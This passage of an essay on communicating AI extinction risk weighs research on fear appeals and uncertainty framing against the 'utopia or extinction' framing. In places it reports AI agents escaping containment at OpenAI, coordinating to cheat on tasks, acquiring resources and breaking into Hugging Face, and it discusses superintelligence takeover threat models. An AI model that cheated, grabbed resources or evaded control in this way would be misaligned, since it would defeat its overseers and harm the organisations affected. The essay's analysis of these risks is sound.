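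These analyses also measure the effect of frightening content, not of fear itself. Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. According to *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety research, some psychologists doubt that emotions directly cause behaviour and argue that fear makes people reflect on what they did and learn from it. Researchers and health bodies still disagree about whether to use fear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours it, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective.

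### Dire climate messages and belief in a just world

Some people believe that the world is fair and people generally get what they deserve. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire warnings about global warming threaten this belief, and that people protect it by denying the warming. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone, whatever they had done, would threaten that belief at least as much.

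In one of two experiments, Feinberg and Willer measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students all read a news article about global warming, but half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the others read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming, according to the association's *global warming warnings can backfire*.

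In the other experiment, 45 people online unscrambled sentences meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world before the researchers measured their scepticism about climate change. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* gives examples such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" for one group and "Often, justice will not prevail" for the other. Feinberg and Willer concluded that dire messages made firm believers in a just world more sceptical if the messages offered no solution, and less sceptical if they did.

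These samples were far too small to establish the claim. Even a comparison between two halves of the 97 students would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 0.57 standard deviations. For the 45 online participants, the minimum is 0.83. The average fear appeal has an effect of 0.29. Feinberg and Willer also needed to show that the message affected two kinds of people differently, which takes a much larger sample. They later wrote, with two colleagues, that the original studies were underpowered, that public opinion about climate change had shifted, and that the results needed reassessment (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*).

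### The 63-country tournament

A much larger study tested a doom message against ten other ways of encouraging climate action. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 approaches or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page.

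The doom message, which aimed to provoke negative emotions about the consequences of climate change, increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group. On average, none of the 11 approaches lowered belief in climate change or support for climate policy, but the doom message appeared to reduce policy support among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. This last finding is more tentative than the averages because the researchers estimated initial belief statistically instead of measuring it before the message.

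Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a vivid account of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which would be a form of fatalism. Their other results give reason to doubt this. Three approaches that did not rely on doom also reduced tree planting: making climate change feel closer, inviting people to work together, and writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future. The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, so people may have run out of time or patience for the number task. That may not be the whole explanation, because some negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time.

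Half of all participants completed all eight pages of the task, so they had no way to do more after an effective message. Someone who has just read that climate change threatens humanity might also reasonably prefer a carbon tax to planting eight trees, so declining the task is weak evidence of fatalism.

In a linked study, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did. But neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than a simple rule, such as assuming no effect. This is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of confident advice about which messages make people act, even from specialists.

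More recent climate research has continued to study action, but it does little to settle the question of fatalism. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports another tournament, in which telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental organisations promote this method. Believing that nothing can be done is only one of many reasons people might not respond to this information.

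### Fear of nuclear war

Warnings about nuclear war are the closest precedent for warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, and about 100 million people watched it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak as evidence that the film made people think more about nuclear weapons. They also credit the film with changing public opinion and policy.

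The policy claim is hard to test because almost everyone who might have been in a control group could have seen the film or heard about it. President Ronald Reagan watched it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", but his reaction is poor evidence of how a mass audience responded, and he had other reasons to negotiate with the Soviet Union. The film also can't have caused the rise of the American peace movement, because about a million people rallied against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, 17 months before the broadcast.

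The movement's main demand was that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners for this "freeze" could offer a definite action along with the warning, and polls found large majorities in favour of it. Most supporters still did nothing. In a 1987 review of research on people's reactions to nuclear war, the psychologist Susan Fiske reported that the public expected such a war to be horrific but seldom worried about it and took little political action. She linked activism to the belief that one's own political efforts could make a difference. This suggests that many inactive supporters had low personal efficacy, like Helen, and were not fatalists.

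Witte puts nuclear accidents and fallout among the dangers that people dread and feel unable to control, so her model predicts that people will avoid the subject. But after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, people near the French nuclear power stations at Chinon and Civaux wanted to know more about protection. In a poll that Witte quotes, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. Witte criticises the European authorities for reassuring people about safety when people were asking what could be done.

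Trippenbach and colleagues think the nuclear case doesn't apply to AI because people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but the freeze campaign also had a simpler demand and an obvious adversary to negotiate with. With only one film and one movement, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

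### Do reminders of death make people dismiss warnings?

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on terror management theory, the idea that people manage their fear of death by defending their self-esteem and worldview. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers these defences, so most people will dismiss it. They offer this as one reason extinction messages came last in their ranking.

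The theory's central experimental finding has a mixed record. In a 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an essayist who praised the United States over one who criticised it. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a substantial average effect. But when 21 laboratories later repeated the 1994 experiment with 2,220 participants, in a project called Many Labs 4, they did not find the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's plan required. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the effect among the ones that had received advice.

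Even if the effect is real, defending one's country is different from dismissing a warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about warnings using the 89 of their 248 samples that involved messages with the word "death". They found no support for the predictions, but their results are less clear-cut than that. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. When researchers waited more than two weeks, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.35. This roughly fits the theory, which predicts that people push away thoughts of death at first and respond constructively later. But the comparisons are between different studies on different subjects, and the differences are too uncertain to establish the pattern.

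People did seem to resist one kind of message, warnings that mentioned death and asked them to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect was −0.11, although the true effect could easily be zero. The closest equivalent in AI would be asking engineers to stop building systems they are proud of, which is quite different from asking the public to support safety rules.

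The same-day effect of 0.16 was small but positive, so people did not generally dismiss warnings that mentioned death. Similarly, in the study of end-of-world beliefs, people who thought the end was near were more willing than others to support drastic action. Terror management theory therefore gives little reason to expect most people to reject warnings of extinction.

### What carries over to AI

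The table compares the dangers on three features that could affect how people respond to a warning.

| Danger | Personal experience | Expert agreement | An action people know of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and infectious disease | Many people know someone who fell ill | Strong | Stopping smoking or getting vaccinated, which protects the person who does it |
| Climate change | Many people have lived through heatwaves or floods, but may not connect them with warming | Strong on the cause, weaker on how severe it will be | Cutting one's own emissions, which does little alone, or supporting policies |
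| Nuclear war | In 1983, memories of wartime bombing and pictures of Hiroshima | Strong on the destruction, weak on the likelihood | Campaigning for treaties that governments would have to sign |
| Extinction by AI | None, though people use AI and may have heard of smaller incidents | Weak on the likelihood | Petitions and protests for rules whose effects specialists dispute |

The gap between easy and demanding action probably carries over to AI, because few of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition about AI went on to do so. A message about extinction that spreads widely on social media may therefore add few campaigners.

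Evidence about response efficacy is harder to apply to AI. A doctor can point to people who have taken a tetanus vaccine to show that it works, but there is no similar evidence that a pause or a treaty would prevent an AI catastrophe. Readers may be right to put less trust in a message about AI that promises a remedy, so the benefit that Bigsby and Albarracín found for information about response efficacy could well be smaller for AI.

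Disagreement among experts also makes Witte's third step hard to interpret. A smoker who denies that smoking causes cancer is probably protecting himself from fear. Someone who says that warnings about AI are exaggerated may be doing the same, or may agree with the superforecasters that the chance of extinction is very small. Researchers who count every such answer as defensive avoidance would misclassify some reasonable opinions.

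The evidence on extreme fear comes from messages about dangers such as disease, drugs and smoking, none of which would kill everyone, so the finding that more fear neither helps nor harms may not hold for extinction. To test this, researchers would need three equally long texts about AI, describing a mild, a serious and an extreme danger, each with and without an action readers could take. They would need about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average fear appeal's 0.29, and more than 4,000 per group if the effect were closer to the 0.06 for environmental and social concerns.

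## Whether "utopia or extinction" is a fair summary

Naming only two outcomes distorts little if those two account for nearly all the probability. Saying that a tossed coin will land heads or tails, for example, misleads nobody, even though it could land on its edge. But the AI researchers who answered the five-outcome question in 2022 gave the three middle outcomes a combined 61%. Several influential writers think those outcomes are much less likely than that. If they are right, "utopia or extinction" is only a slight simplification.

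### Why the outcome might be extreme

The case for extreme outcomes rests on the claims that people will build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every kind of task), that it will be powerful enough to overrule everyone else, and that it will pursue its aims until it achieves them. The future would then end up close to whatever it aimed at, which would be wonderful if its aims suited people and fatal if they did not. A mediocre future would require a superintelligence that gave up halfway or let people stop it.

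In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue that the fatal outcome is far more likely. To show that AI won't stop at human ability, they point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. They think a superintelligence would very probably have goals, and the wrong ones. They don't find it reassuring that we can't know which goals, because most of the possible ones would be "incompatible with human life". For example, a system that wanted as much computing power as possible would have no reason to leave farmland for people.

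Yudkowsky and Soares write in the central sentence of their 2025 book, quoted by The Decoder, that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by a critic who disputes about half of the book, lists the book's explicit premises. They are that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something whose pursuit would destroy us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Only the first premise, about capability, bears on whether the outcome will be extreme. Someone who accepted it but trusted the safety plans could still expect an extreme outcome, but a much better one.

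The middle could also be temporary. Suppose AI stays useful and sometimes harmful without leading to either extreme, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone builds a superintelligence. The world would have a 60% chance of still being in this middle state after ten years and an 8% chance after fifty. But if better rules and safety research halved the yearly chance every decade, the world would have about a 36% chance of never leaving it. So the case for extremes is stronger for the next century than for the next decade, and it depends on whether people can lower the yearly chance.

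A reviewer for Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Most of the intermediate outcomes would occur before such a system exists.

Events since publication support one part of the argument, that AI systems can pursue ends their developers did not intend. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began getting loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. But as Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. This was a contained accident,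 which is one of the outcomes the two-outcome framing leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that these agents were much weaker than a superintelligence, but that also means the incident can't confirm that a superintelligence would win.

### The same premise with very different odds

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the claim about power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He writes that AI systems of that kind would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to.

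He disagrees with MIRI about whether they would choose to. He argues that the theory that AI will seek power assumes a model pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from. He therefore denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, "from first principles". He still has a weaker concern, that models behave in many strange ways, some of which could be persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else.

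Amodei's evidence comes from models much weaker than the ones he fears, and he grants that models become more coherent as they become more capable. If they eventually become coherent enough to have one settled goal instead of a mixture of motives, his objection to the theory loses much of its force. Neither he nor MIRI can yet show what happens at that level of capability.

Amodei put numbers on his optimism at a conference in September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Asked for his "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI brings disaster, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". Those figures add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for outcomes in between. Yet four months later he listed five kinds of risk, one of which was that a peaceful AI could cause mass unemployment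 or radically concentrate wealth. That would be hard to describe as things going "really, really well". He may have been speaking loosely on stage, but his answer expressed the two-outcome framing in numbers.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects other people's estimates. The table adds those of Hubinger and Amodei.

| Person | Stated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number | Doom, "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust |
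| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Doom |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Doom |

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for a definite event by a deadline, and Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as adding that the risk from present models is low. He fears a superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Hinton has given at least three estimates. Besides the one in the table, Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying 10% within 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50% for "the existential threat". He told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess. Still, the gap between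 Amodei's three-to-one odds of success and the near-certain extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict is far too wide for different definitions alone to explain.

Amodei has since become more worried about the pace of progress. In January he favoured limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He wants time for safety work but does not want to halt progress. His most specific forecast falls between utopia and extinction. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sounded graver that month. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic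 researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Futures between the two endings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected both outcomes in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies greatly while people remained in control. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last stage is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor would also question the comparison with Go. They think there are few real-world tasks at which people are so limited that AI could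 do far better than them, and they predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Some developments in 2026 count against parts of this view. Amodei wrote in January that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI, and in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. But AI spreads most easily in AI laboratories, because the people who make the tools also use them. Their experience is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or courts will change. Data that Anthropic released in September 2025 showed use spreading unevenly, with wealthier countries and more skilled people more likely to benefit, which is one of the outcomes between utopia and extinction.

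The Hugging Face incident is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain away, because they expected ordinary safeguards such as monitoring and access controls to keep AI in check, and OpenAI's safeguards failed to do so. Security experts still drew a conclusion close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that they argue the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

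Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI does more and more of this, institutions have less reason to act on what people want, and people can lose influence without any conflict with AI. Along the way, people might get better medicine and higher incomes while having less and less say.

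This account challenges the idea of a sudden catastrophe more than that of an extreme ending. A permanent loss of human influence is an existential catastrophe by the definition used here, even if everyone survives. So "extinction" is too narrow a term for the bad ending, and the same future may feel like "utopia" for its first few decades. There is little sign yet that institutions have stopped responding to people. In September 2026 Lennard pointed to mass opposition to data centres and to bans on AI in classrooms.

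Concentration of power is similarly hard to place. Amodei lists the risk that a dictator or a rogue company could use AI to gain decisive power over the world. Such a regime would be a terrible intermediate outcome if it fell after 20 years, but close to the worst outcome if AI police and soldiers made it permanent, even though some humans would still be in charge.

The case for extremes depends on three claims. Suppose someone gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, assuming that the claims before it are true. She should then put the chance of an extreme outcome from superintelligence at 0.9³, or 73%. At 70% for each claim, the chance falls to 34%, so she can think every claim more likely than not and still expect a future in the middle. These figures are minimums because AI could produce an extreme outcome in other ways, for example if terrorists used it to make a pathogen. Yudkowsky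 and Soares would put each claim well above 90%, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put the claim about power far below 70%. Their dispute about that claim matters most here, and a speaker who presents "utopia or extinction" as common ground has taken one side of it.

Some scholars object that talk of extremes also narrows the policies governments consider. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared *The Problem* with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms. They conclude that all three camps treat AI's path as fixed. One text per camp is weak evidence, and two of the texts don't fit the conclusion well. Bensinger and colleagues say in *The Problem* that a strong enough policy response can avert catastrophe, and Oldenburg and Papyshev report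 that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable. The study also did not measure whether such talk led any government to consider fewer options.

### How experts and voters rated 18 risks

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 118 experts and 396 American voters about many of these intermediate dangers for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The experts had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences, and the voters came from an online panel. Each person rated 18 risks, including monopolies, loss of privacy, terrorist attacks, a war between the United States and China, and human extinction. They used one slider for each risk's likelihood in the next decade or two and another for its impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

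Voters and experts both considered existential risks much less likely than the other risks but more severe. The difference in likelihood was −1.489 in the statistical model. If that figure is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this type of model, existential risks would get about 18% where a typical other risk got 50%. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did and were more likely to want slower development. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts preferred the companies.

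Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their data can't show whether voters were alarmist or experts were complacent. The expert sample is weak, since only 120 of the 8,000 researchers they emailed agreed to take part. Every slider started at zero, which may have lowered the likelihood ratings, though it should have affected both groups.

We can't tell from the ratings how much probability people place at the extremes. The 18 risks can occur together, so a respondent could give all of them 80%, and the list contains no good outcomes. The correlations between answers are more informative. Voters who thought economic and political dangers likely also tended to think catastrophic ones likely, whereas experts treated them as more separate. Voters may see a financial meltdown or a war as a step towards the worst outcome, which a message that mentions only utopia or extinction leaves out.

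The answers were collected before capable AI agents arrived, so the levels are out of date. The ranking has held up better, since extinction also came last in the October 2026 Ipsos poll.

### Do warnings of extinction advertise the product?

Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Investors who pay for the most powerful technology in history need to believe in its power, and a warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. Bristow and colleagues list other benefits for companies, such as recruiting staff, influencing regulators and encouraging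 rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a pitch for Anthropic as the one company that openly voices its worries.

One reply is that the warnings are older than the products and come from people with little to sell. Ball, who is himself a critic of the warnings, notes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building the product altogether, so their warnings are unlikely to be meant as promotion. They have a book to sell and an institute to fund, but those interests don't depend on Anthropic's share price.

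Serazio's own research also complicates his argument. He found themes of empowerment and efficiency in more than seventy television commercials for AI, so companies seem to prefer reassurance to doom when they advertise to customers. Talk of doom might still work on investors, but Lennard, who also suspects the companies' motives, observed that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. A few days of share prices prove little, because many other things move them.

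Researchers could test whether extinction warnings work as advertising by showing investors the same company prospectus, with or without a warning that the technology could kill everyone, and asking how much they would invest. About 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Judging motive requires other evidence. If companies warn of extinction for profit, their internal documents should describe less risk than their public statements, and staff who own shares should give higher risk estimates than equally informed people who do not. Commitments that put a company at a disadvantage are also evidence of motive. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals do, but whether it slows down depends on other companies and on governments.

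None of these tests would show whether extinction is likely, because a warning can be true or false whatever the speaker stands to gain. Listeners should discount a claim for the speaker's interests when the only evidence is the speaker's word, as with Hubinger's 10%. Those interests matter much less for the claim that AI agents attacked Hugging Face, since people outside OpenAI have investigated it.

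Ball's point about authority is better than his point about motive. He complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world. Being good at training models doesn't make someone good at predicting wars, laws or economies, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave far lower risk estimates than the AI experts. This is a reason to look harder at the arguments, but it doesn't refute them.

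Amodei invites a similar objection when he describes "doomerism" as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, because whether a person sounds religious, like whether she owns shares, has little bearing on the probability of extinction. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the word a slur or at least an ad hominem attack.

### Do the two endings hide present harms?

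Lennard also complains that talk of extinction gives companies a convenient way to avoid discussing the harms AI already causes. She finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres. Bristow and colleagues report the same charge from researchers on bias and inequality, who fear that the focus on extinction draws away money, attention and students. Some researchers on catastrophic risk dispute this, and answer that if nobody can control future AI, working only on today's harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

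That analogy assumes the ship is sinking, which is the point in dispute. The two-outcome framing also hides present harms for a reason unrelated to attention. Bias, surveillance and job losses can occur on the way to either outcome, so they don't count as separate outcomes. The framing leaves out a future in which AI cures cancer and also decides unfairly who gets a mortgage. Bristow and colleagues object for a similar reason to calling such harms "near-term", since these harms will probably persist for the foreseeable future.

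The strongest reply to the charge that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms is Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who read about extinction went on worrying about those harms. Some remedies also address both kinds of risk. Incident reports and outside audits, for example, could catch a biased hiring system as well as an escaping AI agent. Other remedies don't, such as a ban on superintelligence, which would not help a worker whom a biased system has already rejected.

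Researchers could test whether talk of extinction changes what institutions do by tracking government and foundation funding for work on bias, labour and surveillance, and the number of hearings and bills on each subject, in the years around the surges of extinction talk in 2023 and 2026. If funding and legislative activity fell below their earlier trends on these subjects but not on comparable technology issues, Lennard's case would be much stronger. Researchers could also check whether companies that warn of extinction lobby against rules on copyright, privacy or working conditions more than companies that do not.

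## How researchers and institutions should describe catastrophic and beneficial scenarios

Specialists disagree about how likely outcomes between utopia and extinction are, so no one-line summary of AI's prospects will satisfy them all. Writers can still describe the disagreement accurately, and research on communicating about vaccines, climate change and official statistics offers some help. Writers first have to decide whether to inform readers or persuade them.

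### Informing and persuading

Writers who want to inform succeed when readers understand the evidence, whatever they then decide, while writers who want to persuade succeed when readers make a particular decision. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* that a message designed to persuade will naturally play down or omit evidence against its conclusion. Its writer can tell one vivid story, repeat the most alarming estimate and omit the others. Writers who want to inform can't do that, but they don't have to be bland. A 5% chance that everyone dies is frightening, and softening it until nobody felt uneasy would also mislead readers.

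Whether to inform or persuade depends partly on the writer's job. Doctors often have a legal duty to tell patients about risks and benefits, and governments expect civil servants to set out policy options in a similarly balanced way. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* accepts that authorities may also persuade when they have good grounds for thinking they know what the problem is and what people want, as with seat belts. But authorities who hide serious uncertainty or disagreement can hold back research and keep harmful practices going. Specialists disagree seriously about the risk of extinction from AI, which is a reason for public bodies to inform rather than persuade.

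Advocates can reasonably object to balanced prose. To a campaigner who thinks there is a one in four chance that AI will kill everyone, it can seem far too calm for the danger. Waiting for better evidence could be fatal. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Research on other dangers also finds that frightening messages persuade people, at least modestly, and Roniger's frightening article raised support for a pause on AI development.

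This argument justifies urgency but not leaving out information. People can check a fire alarm within minutes, and a false one wastes half an hour. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that quickly, and a mistaken pause in AI development could delay cures for years.

Campaigners can also be open with readers while arguing for a policy. Kerr and colleagues note that one message could give readers balanced information and then openly recommend a course of action. A campaigner could write that she puts the chance of extinction at 25%, that the typical AI researcher says 5%, and that she wants a pause because even 5% is far too high. She could also use the vivid stories of present harms that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, as long as she says how common the harms are.

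### Five rules for communicating evidence

In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues proposed five rules for people who want to inform. The table applies them to AI.

| Rule | What following it would mean for a text about AI |
|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Helping readers to judge a pause or a safety law without steering them towards one |
| Offer balance, not false balance | Describing benefits and dangers according to the strength of the evidence for each |
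| Disclose uncertainties | Saying how far apart the estimates are |
| State evidence quality | Saying that the estimates are opinions, because there is no record of similar events |
| Inoculate against misinformation | Correcting likely misunderstandings, such as the belief that most AI researchers expect extinction |

The second rule is a reason to avoid the two-outcome framing. A speaker who gives paradise and extinction equal prominence suggests that they are about equally likely, even though she may sound balanced.

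Kerr and colleagues tested the five rules together in two preregistered experiments in Britain. In the first, 1,959 adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read one of two texts. The persuasive text, based on the National Health Service's website, described the vaccines as safe and effective. The balanced text gave trial results, how often side effects occurred, and what researchers still didn't know, such as how long protection lasted. Readers rated the two texts similarly trustworthy (5.28 and 5.39 out of 7), and the balanced text didn't make them less willing to have the vaccine.

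The second experiment is closer to AI policy because it concerned a collective decision, whether to build a nuclear power plant. The 1,034 participants trusted the balanced text slightly more than a persuasive one drawn from government documents (4.92 against 4.70), and they also trusted its producers more (4.63 against 4.35). In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who had started out sceptical.

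But the persuasive text produced more support for the power plant than the balanced text did, whatever readers had thought of nuclear power beforehand. This is evidence for the advocate's side. Kerr and colleagues didn't measure support before people read the texts, so they can't tell whether one text raised it or the other lowered it. If the balanced text lowered support by telling readers about drawbacks, their lower support may be better informed.

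Both persuasive texts argued for something, so the results may not hold for warnings. Three of the five researchers had helped write the rules they were testing, although preregistration limited how freely they could pick favourable results.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many officials worry that the public will stop believing them if they admit that a number is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with nearly 5,800 people. In the first, people read a figure for unemployment, global warming or the number of tigers in India. Some read only the figure, while others also read a range, such as 1,945 to 2,491 tigers, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

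Across the first four experiments, giving a range with a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the source. A warning in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, BBC News showed some readers of its website an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those readers noticed that the figure was uncertain but trusted it as much as readers who saw no range. Calling a number "estimated" did not make people see it as uncertain.

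When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, readers saw the number as about equally uncertain. A range for an AI outcome might run from 0.5% to 8%, and some readers may take that for an ordinary margin of error, so a writer should add that the top figure is 16 times the bottom one.

These experiments concerned measurable facts, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept. A range around the unemployment rate also comes from sampling, whereas a range for the probability of extinction from AI comes from conflicting expert estimates. Kerr and colleagues cite experiments in which conflicting information lowered the credibility of a message or its source, so reporting a range could reduce credibility more for AI.

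Admitting that the evidence is weak more clearly lowers trust. One of the two trials in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* tested information about eye protection against COVID-19. People told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than those told it was of high quality. An AI researcher who admits that her figure is only an opinion should expect the same response. Weak evidence deserves less trust, so this lower trust is not a distortion.

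A confident claim may backfire if later evidence contradicts it. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

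Readers of the confident and hedged announcements trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower among readers of the confident version, even though the hedged version was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range. The study was small and the announcement was imaginary, but the result probably applies to AI because estimates of extinction risk change often. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament halved their median estimate in a few months, and Geoffrey Hinton has publicly given at least three different figures.

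### Why words need numbers beside them

Many institutions describe probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%, "very unlikely" for those below 10% and "very likely" for those above 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood these terms. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. In all 25 samples, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

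Some participants saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their answers matched the IPCC's meaning better and varied less, including between languages. In a later paper for the IPCC, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), Budescu recommended always printing a range next to the word, redefining the words to fit ordinary usage, and stopping the ranges from overlapping.

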